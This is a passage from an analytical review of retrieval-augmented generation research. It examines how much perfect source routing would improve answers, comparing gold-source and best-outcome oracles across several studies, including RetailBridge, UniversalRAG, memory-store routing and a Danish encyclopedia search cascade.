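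This small gain is surprising because the routing looked poor. Choi and colleagues scored routing with an F1 that compares the sources a run queried with the gold sources, and gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.54. On Level-1 questions, which need a single source, its routing F1 was 0.69 and its accuracy was 0.73. Gold sources raised Level-1 accuracy by only about one point, which suggests that misroutes did not cause most of the wrong answers.

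Several things could explain the gap. A run that queries the right source and one unnecessary source gets an F1 of only 0.67, although it has missed nothing. Some misrouted questions would probably fail in the right source too. If a plan breaks down early, the run may never query the later sources and so will look misrouted. The routing score was a poor guide to the gain from better routing and to which model would answer best. Qwen3.6-Flash had a higher routing F1 than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.59 against 0.53) but answered fewer questions correctly (39 percent against 47).

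### Why did the right sources lower accuracy?

On Level-2 SQL questions, accuracy fell from 56.1 to 52.7 percent with gold sources. A perfect router should not make a system worse, so either the difference is due to chance or the gold sources are not always the best ones to search.

Chance alone could explain the drop of 3.4 points, or about eight questions. The five runs with gpt-oss-120b scored between 43.6 and 47.4 percent on the 720 Level-2 questions, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If chance affects each question independently, scores on a group a third that size should have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and the difference between two runs should have a standard deviation of about 3.5. The baseline was also the highest-scoring of the five runs at Level 2, two points above their average. Choi and colleagues describe the run-to-run variation as within one point, which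 is true of the average over all questions but not of small groups like this one.

The same caution applies to gains. Gold sources added 4.6 points on Level-3 text questions, more than chance would usually produce, since the runs varied less at that level. But the baseline was the lowest of the five runs there, so the true gain may be somewhat smaller.

Gold labels can also point to a worse route. One RetailBridge question asks for the flat-rate shipping cost of a product, and its label lists the order table and the inquiry texts. The shipping cost is also in a table column, which is much easier to search than the thousands of conversations in the inquiry texts. A gold-source oracle would still send the system to the conversations. Choi and colleagues checked all 16,800 runs of the ten models and found that 5 percent of the correct runs had used a source outside the label. They added these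 sources to the labels as alternatives. The problem is therefore small in RetailBridge, but it could be much larger in collections that repeat more of their content.

Two other drops are harder to attribute to chance. Gold intermediate answers lowered accuracy on Level-2 SQL questions by 9.2 points, and the gold plan lowered it on Level-2 text questions by 7.1 points. Choi and colleagues do not explain either drop. The later steps may work better with the model's own plan and wording than with a plan or answers supplied from outside, much as correcting one step of the captioning program sometimes made the captions worse. This is a guess, because checking it would require the individual answers.

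### Is the difficulty in crossing sources or in finding the evidence?

In their abstract, Choi and colleagues name "multi-source chaining" as the dominant bottleneck. This is hard to reconcile with their analysis of the oracle results, where they conclude that the main difficulty is retrieving the evidence.

The first conclusion rests on comparing questions that need one source with questions that need several, but which group scores higher depends on the scoring method. When a program checks whether the reference answer appears word for word in the reply, all ten models do worse on the multi-source questions at Level 3. When a language model judges the meaning, eight of the ten do better on them, including gpt-oss-120b (30.2 percent against 25.0 percent on single-source questions). The language model's scores are more trustworthy here because they agreed almost perfectly with those of human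 graders.

The two groups also contain different questions. Choi and colleagues note that most of the multi-source text questions at Level 3 go through the sales scripts, the easiest collection to search, with only 287 documents. By comparison, there are 18,749 inquiries, averaging 5,730 characters each. The oracle experiment avoids this problem because it tests the same questions on a changed system.

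Accuracy on Level-1 questions allows a further check. If each step of a longer question were as hard as a Level-1 question of the same kind, and the steps failed independently, accuracy would be the Level-1 figure squared at Level 2 and cubed at Level 3.

| Steps | SQL, predicted | SQL, measured | Text, predicted | Text, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 85.7% | – | 62.5% |
| 2 | 73.4% | 56.1% | 39.1% | 40.0% |
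| 3 | 62.9% | 38.1% | 24.4% | 22.1% |

The text results are close to the prediction, so repeated failures of single text searches can account for the decline. The SQL results fall well below it, which suggests that linking the steps causes additional errors. The gold plan raises SQL accuracy to 69.0 percent at Level 2 and 59.4 percent at Level 3, most of the way to the predicted values. The calculation is rough because the steps of a long question may not resemble the Level-1 questions, but the oracle results for text support the same conclusion. Even with the intermediate answers supplied, the system answered only 43.3 percent of Level-3 text questions.

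The bottleneck in this system therefore depends on the kind of evidence. In the tables, single lookups mostly work but the planning fails, while in the text collections, the search fails even when it is run on the right one. Moving between sources adds little detectable difficulty in these results. A newer model might plan better and close much of the SQL gap, but it would still depend on the search to find the right conversation.

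### Gold sources and best outcomes

Annotators can mark which source contains an answer, but they can't easily mark which search method or model will produce it, since that depends on the system. Studies of those choices therefore often use a *best-outcome oracle*, which runs every option on each question and then selects the one that scored best.

This oracle credits routing with correct answers that are due to chance. Suppose two methods each have a 60 percent chance of answering any question correctly, independently of each other. Both fail on 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, of questions, so the best-outcome oracle scores 84 percent. But no router could average more than 60 percent, because the two methods are equally good on every question. With five such methods, the oracle would score about 99 percent.

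The same 84 percent can also come from real differences between the methods, which a router could use. One method might always succeed on a certain 60 percent of the questions, and the other might always succeed on a further 24 percent. Running the selected method for each question a second time distinguishes the two cases. Accuracy stays at 84 percent if the differences are real and falls to 60 percent if they are luck.

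In *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2016) found this bias in research on programs that test whether a logical formula can be true. Many of these programs make random choices, so their running time varies between attempts. Researchers usually ran each program once per problem and took the fastest program's time as the ideal. Cameron and colleagues showed that this method makes a collection of identical copies of one program look faster than a single copy.

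They then ran 21 such programs 50 times on each of 50 problems. The usual method gave an average of 5,961 seconds, with heavy penalties for unsolved problems. Choosing the program with the best average on each problem gave 8,367 seconds, and always using the best single program gave 21,350. The usual method overstated the possible gain by about 15 percent. The bias grew with the number of randomized programs and shrank when they averaged over more runs.

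Averaging over only a few repetitions is not enough. If each of the two 60 percent methods runs five times on every question and the oracle takes the higher average, the oracle still scores 72 percent. Choosing the method on one set of runs and scoring it on another fixes this.

Repeating the runs doesn't help when each option always gives the same output, because lucky successes repeat too. An oracle can still find which option happened to be right, but a router that sees only the question may be unable to predict it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of supplying stored or generated memory to Mistral-7B, a small and old model. Their best-outcome oracle beat the trained router by 3.0 to 9.1 points on five question sets. They note that adding an option can never lower such an oracle's score, and that a higher score does not mean a usable router could reach it.

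The two kinds of oracle err in different directions. If the gold source is among the options and the later steps are the same, then, averaged over repeated runs:

accuracy with gold sources ≤ accuracy of the best possible router ≤ accuracy of the best-outcome oracle

The best possible router sends each question to the option with the highest chance of success. A gold-source oracle may score lower than this router because the labeled source is not always the best route, while a best-outcome oracle scores higher whenever luck decides which option succeeds. Studies that use different oracles are therefore not comparable, even if both report 7 points of "headroom".

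### Oracles that repair more than one step

An oracle for one step can also improve another, and the whole gain may then be attributed to the first. In a second version of the database experiment, Powell and colleagues merged the results with a formula that favoured documents from highly ranked databases. The oracle supplied that ranking, so it improved the merging as well as the selection. With two databases, the oracle's lead over CORI was 16.7 points in this version, compared with 14.9 when the merging ignored the ranking.

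The gold sources in RetailBridge have a similar side effect. They are given as one source per step, which also reveals the number of steps in the question. The gain of 1.6 points may therefore come partly from help with planning. A gold-source oracle also removes unnecessary sources that the router would have searched, along with some distractors. To measure misroutes alone, researchers can add the missing gold sources to the router's choice without removing the unnecessary ones.

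Gold evidence is the broadest repair because, in RetailBridge, it replaces routing, planning, the transfer of intermediate results and the search. The large gain it brings therefore cannot be credited to the search alone. It also makes reading easier than in normal use, because the reader receives the passages from which the questions were built, without the distractors that a real search returns. The annotators had also already rejected questions that this evidence could not answer. The 97 to 99 percent accuracy shows that gpt-oss-120b can read clean and complete evidence. A fairer test of reading would insert the gold passages among those the search returned and keep the prompt at its usual length.

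## How much would perfect routing improve the answers?

Using gold sources raised accuracy by only 1.6 points in the simulated shop of Choi and colleagues. In other systems, perfect routing would add anywhere from almost nothing to 16 points or more. Much of this spread depends on whether the perfect router replaces a good router, a poor one, a single source used for every question, or a search of all sources.

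### A trained router that nearly matches the oracle

*UniversalRAG* (Yeo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can search text, tables, images and video. Its router has seven options: no retrieval, short paragraphs, longer documents, tables, images, video clips and whole videos. It can also combine several. One test question asks how many statues of people are on the Michigan Soldiers' and Sailors' Monument. The reader model counted eight from a paragraph that mentions four male and four female figures, and six from images in which some statues were hidden. It gave the correct answer, nine, when it had both sources.

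They compared a prompted router with trained ones on ten datasets. The prompted router was GPT-5, which they gave a description of the options and some examples. It picked the right modality (text, table, image or video) 68.2 percent of the time. The best trained router, Qwen3-VL-2B, is a much smaller model, but it was right 95.3 percent of the time. The reader was Qwen3-VL-8B throughout. The table shows the average scores, including those on six further datasets that the trained router was not trained on.

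| How the system chooses | Ten familiar datasets | Six unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 31.75 | 37.85 |
| Searches everything | 34.07 | 39.15 |
| Never searches | 35.59 | 38.75 |
| Always searches paragraphs | 37.26 | 42.62 |
| GPT-5 router | 39.26 | 44.39 |
| Trained router | 42.40 | 44.07 |
| Oracle | 42.45 | 46.24 |

On the familiar datasets, the oracle would add 8.4 points to a system that searches everything, 3.2 points to the GPT-5 router and 0.05 points to the trained one. The pattern was similar with two other readers, InternVL3.5-8B and Molmo2-4B, where the trained router finished about 0.2 points below the oracle. (Another table in the paper gives GPT-5 a score of 41.68 on the familiar datasets. This is the score of the smallest trained router, so it is probably a copying error.)

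The trained router beat GPT-5 by 27 points in choosing the modality, 13 points in recall at 5 and 3 points in the final score. The large improvement in routing led to a much smaller one in the answers, although these measures do not cover exactly the same questions, because recall is undefined for questions that need no retrieval.

One reason is that the search often missed needed items even in the right source. With the trained router, the first result supplied only 21.4 percent of the needed items, and the first five supplied 44.8 percent. A perfect router could have done little about this. Another reason is that some datasets hardly depend on the choice of source. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the system scored 74.3 percent with the GPT-5 router and 74.4 percent with the oracle. The choice mattered more on HybridQA, whose questions need both a table and text. There,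 exact match rose from 5.0 percent with the GPT-5 router to 10.6 percent with the oracle.

### What the dataset labels hide

The trained router's near-perfect result is weaker evidence of routing ability than it seems. Nobody had marked the best source for each question, so Yeo and colleagues labeled whole datasets instead, such as "paragraph" for all Natural Questions items and "document" for all HotpotQA items. The router was trained and tested on these labels, so it could score well by recognizing which dataset a question came from.

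The oracle follows the dataset labels too. On seven of the ten datasets, its scores are identical to those of a system that always uses one option, so they don't show how much a router would gain by treating two questions from the same dataset differently. On HybridQA, the trained router beat the oracle by ten exact matches out of 2,000, although a difference that small could be chance. The 0.05-point gap is between the trained router and routing by dataset label, and the best possible router might score higher than the oracle.

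Results on the unfamiliar datasets better indicate how the trained router would work in practice. Its accuracy across all seven options fell from 95.8 to 71.3 percent, and its score was 2.2 points below the oracle's. GPT-5, which had not been trained on the labels, reached 77.4 percent accuracy and scored 1.9 points below the oracle. Using the trained router when it was confident and GPT-5 otherwise narrowed the gap to 1.5 points. The trained router's advantage over always searching paragraphs fell from 5.1 points to 1.5.

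All these averages come from a single run and mix accuracy, exact match and measures of text overlap, so a difference of a few tenths of a point means little. The models also predate the current generation.

### A poor router can be worse than none

*Did You Check the Right Pocket?* (Gaikwad, 2026) tests routing in an assistant that remembers earlier conversations. Its memory has four stores: the current conversation, a list of facts about the user, summaries of past conversations, and full transcripts. The system pastes the entire contents of the chosen stores into the prompt, so retrieval can't miss anything in them, and a wrong answer must come from routing or reading.

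Gaikwad compared 12 ways of choosing stores on 150 questions. The readers were GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, both several generations old.

| Stores in the prompt | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 85.3% | 86.7% | 299 |
| All except transcripts | 85.3% | 84.7% | 591 |
| All four | 83.3% | 81.3% | 787 |
| User facts and past summaries | – | 74.0% | 406 |
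| Rule-based router | 69.3% | 70.7% | 379 |
| None | – | 14.0% | 0 |

The rule-based router looks for certain phrases. "What is my" sends a question to the user facts, and "list all" sends it to the past summaries and the transcripts. If no rule applies, the router generally uses the user facts and past summaries. With GPT-4o-mini, this router scored 10.6 points lower than pasting in all four stores without routing, and 3.3 points lower than using its default pair for every question. Perfect routing would add 16 points to this router's score, but pasting in all four stores would provide most of that gain.

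The oracle's accuracy is much closer to that of the fixed set of three stores. With GPT-4o-mini, the oracle answered three more questions correctly, and with GPT-3.5-turbo the two tied. Gaikwad treats only differences above four points as statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that perfect routing answers more accurately than this fixed set. The oracle needs about half as many tokens, though, which lowers the cost.

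The oracle's advantage over using all four stores is larger, at 5.4 points for GPT-4o-mini. Extra stores can mislead the model. When GPT-4o-mini received every store and was asked for the user's current manager, it sometimes named Michael Torres, because a past summary mentioned him as the manager before a reorganization. With only the user facts, it consistently gave the right name, Jennifer Williams.

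The oracle and the use of all stores differ by eight questions, and six of those come from a group of 50 with long stores, of about 1,000 tokens each. But GPT-4o-mini scored 38 percent on this group with no memory, compared with 2 percent on the other 100 questions. The model can't have learned the answers in training, because the facts concern an invented user. Some of these questions may be easy to guess, or the scoring may be too generous, since it checks whether the reference answer appears as a string in the reply.

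The oracle also depends on labels that rules assigned by question type. Under these rules, "list all" questions and questions about earlier states need the transcripts. But the fixed set of three stores leaves the transcripts out and still nearly matches the oracle, possibly because the summaries repeat some of the same facts. In the examples of memory contents, the user's weight before a diet, 185 pounds, is in both a transcript and the summary of that conversation. Leaving out the transcript would count as a misroute for a question about this weight, but the reader would still have the answer.

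Gaikwad attributes 12 percent of the router's errors to missing stores and 18 percent to reading, which leaves 70 percent unexplained. These figures are probably percentages of all questions, not of errors, because they total 30 percent and the router's system got 29.3 percent of all questions wrong. In that case, the router left out a needed store twice as often as the 6 percent measured in a separate test on 1,000 synthetic questions. The breakdown therefore cannot show how much of the 16-point loss comes from missing stores and how much from unnecessary ones.

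### Ten collections of text

Language models also did poorly as routers in Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), *RAG in the Wild*. Three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, chose either one of ten collections or no retrieval for each question. The collections included Wikipedia, medical abstracts, books and computer code, and the questions came from MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Routing often led to less accurate answers than searching all ten collections, and sometimes to less accurate answers than no retrieval. Asking the router to reason step by step helped only slightly, and larger routers were no better.

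In Yeo and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B router beat searching everything by more than five points. The options there were easier to tell apart. A question about a scene in a video clearly needs video, but a question about a disease might be answered from Wikipedia, a medical abstract or a web page.

Xu and colleagues see a need for routing because some questions were answered correctly only with one particular collection. With Llama-3.1-8B as the reader, these made up 8 to 39 percent of questions, depending on the dataset. Some of these successes are probably luck, especially on multiple-choice tests, where a model that guesses ten times will sometimes be right once. On MMLU, computer code was the only collection that led to a correct answer for 1.9 percent of questions, and Wikipedia was the only one for 1.3 percent. Code is unlikely to be the more useful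 source for exam questions in history, law and medicine.

The collections differed much more on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Searching only Wikipedia led to the correct answer for 23.8 percent of questions, while searching only the code collection did so for 0.3 percent. But a router would help little there either, because always searching Wikipedia worked nearly as well as searching everything. Perfect routing helps only if the sources differ and the best one changes from question to question.

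### Where routing is the larger loss

*Regime-Conditional Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) examines the second search in two-hop questions, where the best search method does depend on the question. To answer "What nationality is the director of Film X?", a system first finds the film's page, which has a sentence naming the director. Adding that sentence to the second query helps the system find the director's page. If the question asks which of two named people was born earlier, the added sentence is only noise because the question already contains both names.

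A small trained classifier decides whether to add the sentence. Bacellar tested it on 881 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA and measured how often the needed second page was among the first five results.

| Second query | Recall at 5 | Missed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 84.2% | 139 |
| Sentence always added | 89.3% | 94 |
| Trained router | 89.8% | 90 |
| Perfect choice of sentence | 91.3% | 77 |
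| Best-outcome oracle for routing | 95.9% | 36 |

Perfect routing would remove more than half of the 90 misses that remain with the trained router, while perfect sentence choice would remove only 13. Bacellar puts the remaining loss at 4.6 points for routing and 0.2 for sentence choice, but 4.6 is the difference between the two oracles. Measured from the trained router, the gap is 6.1 points for routing and 1.5 for sentence choice.

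This gain is in recall. The study did not have a model answer the questions, and the effect on answers would probably be smaller. In the HotpotQA results for Gemma3 12B described earlier, accuracy was about 28 points higher when the search found both gold paragraphs than when it found only one. If finding the second page helped as much here, 6.1 points of recall would raise accuracy by about 1.7 points. Bacellar also included only questions for which the first search had succeeded. In a full pipeline, the first search would fail for some questions before they reached this choice, so the gain would be smaller still.

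The gain also depends on how much the plain search misses. On HotpotQA, searching with only the question found 85.6 percent of the second pages, and the trained router added 1.1 points, which could be chance. On MuSiQue, the plain search found only 64.4 percent, and the same router added 5.3 points without any training on that dataset.

### Where routing is already near perfect

In *Toward an AI-Native Internet*, Bilal, Qazi and Canini (2025) propose a web in which publishers run their own searchable servers. A directory of short document summaries directs an AI system to the servers it should search. In a 2026 revision, they tested the design with ten servers, gpt-5-mini as the reader, and 100 questions from each of three benchmarks. The router picked the right servers for nearly every question and the search nearly always found the right documents, so a perfect router would have improved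 the results by almost nothing.

The losses came later and differed by benchmark. LOONG's questions are about company filings, and half of those used here compare figures from several companies. For these comparisons and for HotpotQA, the search returned all the needed passages for only 40 to 60 percent of questions. For LOONG questions about a single figure, it returned the evidence for 98 percent, but gpt-5-mini answered only 79 percent correctly, so the loss was in reading the evidence. On BrowseComp+, a set of puzzles with many clues, Bilal and colleagues found that the search returned at least one copy of the answer for 80 percent of questions and every copy for 44 percent.

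The test made routing easy. The directory could return up to five of the ten servers for each part of a question, so even a random choice of five would have included any given server half the time. The test did not measure how routing accuracy changes with more servers, and the real web would have millions.

Routing can be very useful even when a perfect router would not improve the answers further. Bilal and colleagues also tried searching all the documents in a single index. The routed system was about as accurate as the single index on HotpotQA, but three to four times as accurate on LOONG. Company filings contain nearly identical tables, and in the single index the first relevant passage often ranked below the hundredth place. Searching fewer companies at a time removed many of the similar tables. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because the routed system took the top passages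 from each chosen server and may have given the reader model more text.

### When is perfect routing worth much?

Two further studies help to explain the differences. *Anchored Confabulation* looks at the choice between plain retrieval and graph retrieval, which follows links between related facts. In *Anchored Confabulation* (2026), plain retrieval averaged 19.5 F1, graph retrieval 47.2, and the oracle 48.0. The router tested in the paper closed only 10.4 percent of the distance between plain retrieval and the oracle, while always using graph retrieval would have closed 97 percent. (On MuSiQue, the router beat the oracle. This would be impossible if both chose between the same two answers, so the comparison between them is only rough.)

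*RAGCompass* (Six, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests routing among five search methods, with Llama-3.1-8B as the reader. The best single method averaged 27.8 F1, the paper's router 35.5, and an oracle that always picked the method with the best outcome 75.1. These scores cover only the 18.7 percent of questions on which the best two methods differed by at least 5 points, so the large gap between the router and the oracle does not apply to all questions. On the other questions, either the best two methods were nearly tied or no method led to a correct answer.

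The following table compares perfect routing with the best fixed choice and with the routers that the researchers tested.

| Study | Gain over the best fixed choice | Gain over a tested router |
|---|---|---|
| Yeo and colleagues, familiar datasets | 5.2 | 0.05 (trained), 3.2 (GPT-5) |
| Yeo and colleagues, unfamiliar datasets | 3.6 | 2.2 (trained), 1.9 (GPT-5) |
| Gaikwad, GPT-4o-mini | 2.0 | 16.0 |
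| *Anchored Confabulation* | 0.8 | about 26 |
| Bacellar, recall only | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Six and colleagues, selected questions only | 47.3 | 39.6 |

If perfect routing does much better than a tested router, the router may simply be bad. In Gaikwad and *Anchored Confabulation*, a developer could get most of the gain by removing the router and using one good setting for every question. The gain over the best fixed setting better measures what routing can contribute. It is small when one setting works for nearly all questions, and larger when different questions need different settings.

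Perfect routing also helps more when the choice of route affects many questions. In *RAGCompass*, the router trails the oracle by 39.6 points on the selected questions. These questions account for 51.4 percent of the total gap, which implies a difference of about 14 points over all questions. Some of that difference is probably unreachable, because an oracle that picks the best outcome from five options also benefits from lucky answers.

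How much a routing mistake harms the answer matters as much as how often it happens. A misroute is harmful when only one source contains the evidence, as with the tables in HybridQA, but may not matter when another source repeats it, as with the user's weight in Gaikwad's memory stores. Searching unnecessary sources is harmful when they contain outdated facts or many similar passages, so perfect routing has a larger advantage over searching every source in those cases.

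Routing a question to the right source helps only if the search can find the evidence there. Better search therefore makes correct routing more useful, as it did in the invented shop. The small gain in RetailBridge might also grow if its text search improved.

Finally, perfect routing can improve an answer only if the reader model needs the retrieved text. Xu and colleagues found that searching all ten collections raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the science and engineering questions in MMLU from 47.2 to 53.3 percent, but raised GPT-4o's only from 77.3 to 77.5 percent. Newer models can answer still more of these questions without retrieval, so better routing would probably change few of their answers. Routing matters more for questions about a company's own order records, which no model could have learned in training.

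## Can a router know where the answer lies before it has searched?

A router usually receives only the question, which is sometimes enough to choose the right source. A question about a scene in a video needs the video, for example, and Yeo and colleagues' trained router picked the right kind of source for nearly every question like those in its training data. But the question's wording reveals much less about whether a particular search of a particular collection will find the answer. In May 2026, Hussain and Nielbo published a detailed test of this on the Danish National Encyclopedia, where the source is always the same and the router chooses how to search it.

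### One encyclopedia, five ways to search it

The queries included 1,000 real ones from the encyclopedia's logs and 3,000 synthetic ones. Each query went through five search methods over the same roughly 240,000 articles. Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open-weight model, wrote an answer after each search, producing 20,000 results.

Two of the methods are dense searches, one with a reranker. The combined search merges a keyword search with a dense one. The other two methods have a language model rewrite the query first. Query expansion adds related terms, and HyDE searches with a drafted answer. The table shows the results for the real queries.

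| Search method | Queries with any documents | Overall score | Score when there were documents | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 62.6% | 3.06 | 4.29 | 33 |
| Dense with reranker | 62.8% | 3.09 | 4.32 | 33 |
| Combined | 72.2% | 3.41 | 4.34 | 37 |
| Query expansion | 77.9% | 3.60 | 4.34 | 60 |
| HyDE | 86.4% | 3.94 | 4.41 | 96 |
| Best-outcome oracle | – | 4.40 | – | – |

The overall score is the 1-to-5 judge score described earlier, which averages ratings for support from the sources and for addressing the question. An empty search gets 1. If c is the share of queries with documents and q is their average score, then

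overall score = c × q + (1 − c) × 1

For HyDE, this gives 0.864 × 4.407 + 0.136 = 3.944.

Empty searches receive the minimum score because the assistant declines to answer without documents. Hussain and Nielbo acknowledge that this rule makes empty searches dominate the score by construction. Whether the search returned anything explains 69 to 83 percent of the variation in scores on the real queries, and the five methods differ by only 0.12 points when they retrieve documents.

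The rule also penalizes an empty search more than one that returns the wrong articles. If the search returns unrelated articles and the model replies that they do not contain the answer, the judge must give that reply 1 for addressing the question but can still give it 5 for staying within its sources, for an average of 3.

### Do real users need rewritten queries?

Rewriting is slow, so it matters how many queries need it. Hussain and Nielbo conclude that 27.8 percent of real users' queries do, while estimates based on synthetic queries exceed 90 percent. They call this gap the "Coverage Illusion".

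However, the two figures measure different things. The combined search returned nothing for 27.8 percent of real queries. A search with rewriting returned something for over 90 percent of synthetic queries, but many of those would have succeeded without rewriting. Under the rule used for real queries, 21 to 38 percent of the synthetic ones need rewriting, depending on the set. The 27.8 percent for real queries falls in the middle of that range.

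Synthetic queries overstate the benefit of rewriting, but by less than the headline suggests. When the choice of method made a large difference, a rewriting method was best for 52 percent of the real queries and 63 to 78 percent of the synthetic ones. The share of queries for which HyDE found documents was higher than the combined search's share by 32.9 percentage points on one synthetic set but only about 15 points on another, compared with 14.2 points on the real queries.

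The likely reason is that people and models phrase queries differently. GPT-5.2 wrote 1,000 questions from encyclopedia articles, and GPT-3.5 Turbo turned each into a keyword phrase and a conversational question, which made three sets. A real user might type "Menneskets anatomi" (human anatomy), which a keyword search can match directly to an article. A synthetic keyword query reads "impressionisme fransk maleri 1800-tal stil" (impressionism French painting 19th-century style), and an article on the subject may not use all those words. HyDE had its 32.9-point advantage on the synthetic keyword queries, but length is not the cause, because they average 6.5 words and the real ones 7.0.

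### Choosing before the search and after it

If the combined search is enough for 72.2 percent of real queries, a router could in principle identify them and skip the rewriting. Hussain and Nielbo tried hand-written rules, trained classifiers, a fine-tuned language encoder and models that predict each method's score. For training and most of the testing, they used only high-contrast queries, for which the best and worst methods scored at least 1.5 points apart. This left 2,206 of the 4,000 queries, including 609 real ones. Scores on these queries can't be compared with scores on the full set of real queries, so the table lists them separately.

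| How the system chooses | High-contrast test set (442 real and synthetic queries) | All 1,000 real queries |
|---|---|---|
| Always HyDE | 4.258 | 3.944 |
| Best classifier | 4.269 | 3.954 |
| Cascade | – | 4.084 |
| Best-outcome oracle | 4.733 | 4.404 |

The best classifier closed about 2 percent of the gap between HyDE and the oracle on each set. A model that predicted scores closed 3.7 percent in a separate test on high-contrast queries. The rules and the fine-tuned encoder did worse than always using HyDE, and richer representations of the query mostly made the classifiers worse. Given another 5,000 real queries, the best classifier sent more than 90 percent of them to HyDE, so it had learned little beyond which method is best on average.

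The cascade needs no training. It runs the combined search first and stops if any documents come back. If none do, it tries query expansion, then HyDE, and declines to answer if all three return nothing. On the full set of real queries, it closed 30 percent of the gap to the oracle. It also cut the average time from 96 to 66 seconds, because 72.2 percent of queries stopped at the first step. The 15.5 percent that reached HyDE took longer than before, about 161 seconds in the test.

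A simpler version, which goes straight to HyDE when the combined search finds nothing, scores 0.124 points above always using HyDE. Both systems use HyDE for the 278 queries where the combined search finds nothing, so the whole gain comes from the other 722. On those, the two methods tied 59.6 percent of the time. The combined search scored higher on 21.2 percent, by 2.0 points on average, and HyDE scored higher on 19.3 percent, by 1.3 points on average.

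HyDE's larger losses seem to come mainly from searches that returned nothing. Hussain and Nielbo instead attribute them to drift, in which the drafted answer leads the search from the right article to a neighbouring one. But in their results, HyDE scored slightly higher than the combined search (4.60 against 4.52) on the 500 real queries for which all five methods returned documents, so its net loss comes from the remaining 222. The published averages imply that HyDE returned nothing for at least 23 of these, and probably more, and it lost up to 4 points on each. Much of the cascade's gain thus seems to come from avoiding empty searches, which the score penalises most.

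The result does not carry over to every pipeline, because the cascade can escalate only if its first search can return nothing, and many searches always return their closest matches. Even when a search can return nothing, the documents it does return may not be useful. For 15 percent of all real queries, the cascade stopped after the combined search returned documents that the judge rated 3 or lower out of 5 for relevance. Requiring at least two or three documents before stopping lowered the score slightly.

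### The same kind of question in different collections

Hussain and Nielbo conclude that analyzing a query alone cannot reveal whether it needs rewriting, because that depends on what the index contains. *RAGRouter-Bench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support. It ran 7,727 questions on four collections: Wikipedia text, literature, legal documents and medical textbooks. With DeepSeek-V3 as the reader, plain dense retrieval beat graph retrieval on factual questions about literature, 83.7 to 70.7 percent, but lost on factual questions about legal documents, 54.9 to 61.6 percent.

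The contrast was far larger on the Wikipedia text, where graph retrieval scored 90.2 percent on factual questions and plain retrieval scored 11.1 percent. Part of that gap may be due to how the questions were produced. The Wikipedia text comes from MuSiQue, which has no single-step factual questions, so Wang and colleagues generated them with a language model.

So a rule such as "use plain retrieval for factual questions" would work in one collection and fail in another. A router trained on a single collection could learn what works there without searching. But the Danish routers were trained this way and still failed, because they had difficulty telling apart two queries of the same kind when only one matched the wording of an article.

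### Reading the passages before choosing

The Danish cascade checks only whether the search returned anything, whereas the router that Six and colleagues published in November 2026 evaluates the passages themselves. Five search methods each return five passages, and a small reranker scores each set against the question. A second component then compares the five sets and picks one for the reader, Llama-3.1-8B. The router was trained on the quality of the answer that each set produced.

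The router that reads the passages scored 35.5 F1, against 27.8 for the best single method. Of three routers that do not read the passages, two saw only the question and scored 26.5 and 26.1. The third also saw the numerical scores that the search methods gave their results, and it reached 28.0.

A router can score below the best fixed method only if it often picks a worse one. One of the two question-only routers sent nearly every question to the same method, which was not the best one for the test questions. This router follows a design by Zhao and colleagues that beat the best fixed method in their own tests. Six and colleagues rebuilt it with a smaller judge model and without the option to skip retrieval, so their result is stronger evidence against question-only routing in this setting than against the original system.

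Reading the passages also helped in unfamiliar collections. Six and colleagues retrained the router without any questions or passages from HotpotQA, and it kept its full gain there. It kept 84 percent of the gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA and about half on MuSiQue when they left out those collections instead. None of the other three routers beat the best fixed method in these tests. However, reading the passages requires all five searches for every question, whereas the cascade usually needs one.

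The gains look smaller once all questions count, because these scores leave out the 14.7 percent for which no search method led to a correct answer and the 66.7 percent for which the two best methods were nearly tied. Over all questions, the router's advantage over the best fixed method falls from 7.70 to 2.28 points. (The best fixed method is a different one in each case, so the two figures do not have quite the same baseline.)

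Routing can still matter when methods nearly tie, because two methods can tie for first place while the other three fail. Questions with near-ties account for about half of the router's remaining gap to the oracle. The router closes 16 percent of the gap between the best fixed method and the oracle on the selected questions and, by a rough calculation from the published figures, 14 percent on all questions.

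### Checking the answer instead of the question

*Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant with two memories of its past conversations. One stores statements as text and retrieves the five closest to the question. The other holds the same facts in a small trained add-on to the model's weights, so the model answers without retrieving anything. On 1,438 questions about eight users, with Qwen3.5-9B as the model, the text memory was right 47.8 percent of the time and the weight memory 59.9 percent.

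The weight memory and the text memory often failed on different questions. The weight memory was right on 309 questions that the text memory got wrong, and the reverse happened on 136. An oracle that picked the better memory for each question would answer 69.3 percent correctly.

Four attempts to predict the better memory gained almost nothing:

- **Similarity between the question and the stored statements** was the same for right and wrong answers from the weight memory, at 0.74 on average.
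- **A classifier** trained on features of the question added at most 0.9 points.
- **The model's confidence in its answer** mostly reflected the answer's length.
- **The probability that the model would decline to answer** was a good guide to whether the question had an answer in the user's history, but no better than chance at predicting whether the weight memory would get it wrong. Routing on it added 1.0 point.

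The successful approach was to answer from the weight memory first and then look for evidence, which raised accuracy to 66.1 percent. The system searches the text memory with both the question and the proposed answer, and a verifier judges whether the stored statements support that answer. If they don't, the model writes a new answer from the retrieved statements.

About two-thirds of the net gain (60 of 89 questions) came from questions about things the user had never mentioned, where the right reply is that nothing is on record. For these questions, the weight memory tends to invent an answer, such as a salary or a body weight, but the text search finds no supporting statement, so the system rejects it. Accuracy fell by 9.9 points on questions that contain a false premise or conflict with an earlier statement. So the check, like the Danish cascade, works best at detecting missing information.

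Fang and colleagues' system often writes a third answer instead of choosing between the two that the oracle compares, so it could have exceeded the oracle's 69.3 percent. Its 66.1 percent is therefore not evidence of a router that closes two-thirds of the gap to the oracle.

### Is the rest of the gap luck?

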